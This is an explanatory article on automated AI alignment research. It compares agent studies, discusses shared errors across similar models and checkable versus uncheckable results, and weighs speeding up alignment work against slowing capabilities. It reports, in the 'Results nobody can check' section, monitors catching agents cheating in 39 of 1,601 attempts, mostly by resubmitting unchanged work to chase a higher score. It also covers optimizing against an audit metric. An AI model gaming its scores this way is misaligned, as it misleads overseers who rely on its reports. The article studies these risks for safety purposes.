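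Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by 3 points (an invented figure), the top score would be about 8 points too high.

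Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for people, exaggerate the gap further because the 20 percent is the average for human proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

The agents mostly improved known techniques. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used one published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This resembles Edison's search for a filament more than the discovery of fission. Adding an AI judge that rejected familiar proposals produced more original ones, but originality did not reliably help. In separate audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

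In the final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap in automated audits covering all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is promising for a plan in which each model helps align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit score, and the audits did not cover everything that Anthropic's full training is meant to achieve.

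### Research that people have to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate funds for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

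The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

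Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely. The persona agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, a result that interested the reviewers.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They disclosed this and repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, though newer models might do better.

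### Why the results differ

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Reduce ten known faults | Answer two open research questions |
| Feedback during the work | Benchmark scores | Written reviews by AI systems |
| Final judge | Benchmarks and automated audits | Authors of the original papers |
| Result | Improvement on all ten | Both papers rejected |

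Both teams used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. A publishable paper is a harder target than a better benchmark score, and the original authors had worked on their questions for months, which may explain part of the difference. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, which more time would not necessarily have fixed. Together, the studies suggest that automated research works where researchers can score success, but it remains unproven where they have to rely on judgment.

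OpenAI's internal figures are consistent with this. Between January and July 2026, its agents generally became more successful at research tasks with a known outcome. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced.

In mathematics, work with a clear score can still include discovery. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind in which a language model proposes programs and a computer tests them. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a comparable method from 1969. Anyone can check that result with algebra, even though its discovery could not have been scheduled. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language, although people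 still have to confirm that the theorem states what they meant. Ordinary written proofs are riskier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models wrote convincing but false proofs.

Automated researchers may therefore speed up open science where a reliable check exists. In alignment, the most open subproblems are largely those without one.

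### Errors that similar models share

Bowkis's team at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that automated alignment research could mislead developers even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Someone has to combine many findings into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers support its safety and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they share their training.

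Human scientists share mistakes too, as they did about uranium in the 1930s, but research groups with different backgrounds can correct one another. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that a field run by one family of models would lose this protection. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would catch results that arose by chance but not a shared false assumption. Using models from several companies alongside human reviewers would help more, though the companies train their models on much of the same text.

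Developers can make agents try different approaches. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few methods, while agents assigned different directions continued to use a wider range and did better. Chen's team found no such benefit when it assigned directions taken from human proposals. Agents that use different methods can also still make the same mistake in interpreting their results.

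### Results nobody can check

Training on human approval may make this worse, because it tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes no person would think to look for. Bowkis's team imagines an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Leike replies that people can follow the work of a human-level researcher. So far, the evidence mostly supports him. Chen's team had each agent describe its method before training, and had another model compare the description with the code. Their monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting unchanged work to try for a higher score by chance. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

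A judgment about what an experiment implies for a much stronger model is harder to check. Later results expose mistaken judgments in most sciences, but in alignment a false assurance of safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for this kind of judgment, and neither is ready:

- *Train them on similar tasks that people can check.* Developers would then have to predict whether the skill carries over, which they cannot yet do reliably.
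- *Break each judgment into parts that people can check.* Some parts would still be matters of opinion, and nobody has a good method for recombining uncertain findings that depend on one another.

The plan therefore depends partly on solving generalization and scalable oversight, which are among the problems automated researchers are meant to work on. It may still succeed if each model is only slightly stronger than the last, because people could use a model they have already checked to help check the next. Researchers can also test oversight methods now, by having non-experts use AI to judge questions whose answers experts already know.

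### A deadline that moves closer

An automated alignment researcher could also make AI more capable, since much of the work is the same. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear self-improving AI, though some people hope it will produce an alignment breakthrough.

Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs eight more years and dangerous AI is six years away. These invented figures illustrate that the speed of alignment research relative to AI development matters most.

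| Alignment research | Capabilities research | Alignment ready in | Dangerous AI in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | Today's pace | 8 years | 6 years | 2 years late |
| 4 times faster | 4 times faster | 2 years | 1.5 years | 6 months late |
| 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 4 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years late |
| 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year early |

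There is reason to fear the outcome in the third row. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities fastest, and capabilities are usually easier to measure than alignment. Chen's team adds that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take longer.

Developers can counter this by assigning more agents and computing power to alignment. But alignment research is hard to separate from general AI research. Pachocki points out that advances in alignment have often depended on general progress. For example, researchers could not monitor written reasoning until models began to produce it.

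### Buying time instead of effort

Slowing the development of more capable AI gives alignment research more time without adding any researchers. In the table's third row, delaying dangerous AI by two and a half years would do as much as speeding up alignment research from twice today's pace to more than five times today's pace.

In September 2026 Pachocki called for both directing automated research toward safety and slowing development when confidence in safety falls behind. He wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

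Slowing work on some models can also shift computing to others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on models in the Astra class because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, those models' use of processors fell by 59.2 percent over the next week. Other models' use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, which implies that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

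OpenAI meant its restrictions to secure one class of models, not to slow the whole field, so they are only a partial test of a slowdown. They still suggest that slowing work on one model can mostly shift computing power to others. If developers shifted it to alignment research instead, a slowdown would add effort to that research as well as time.
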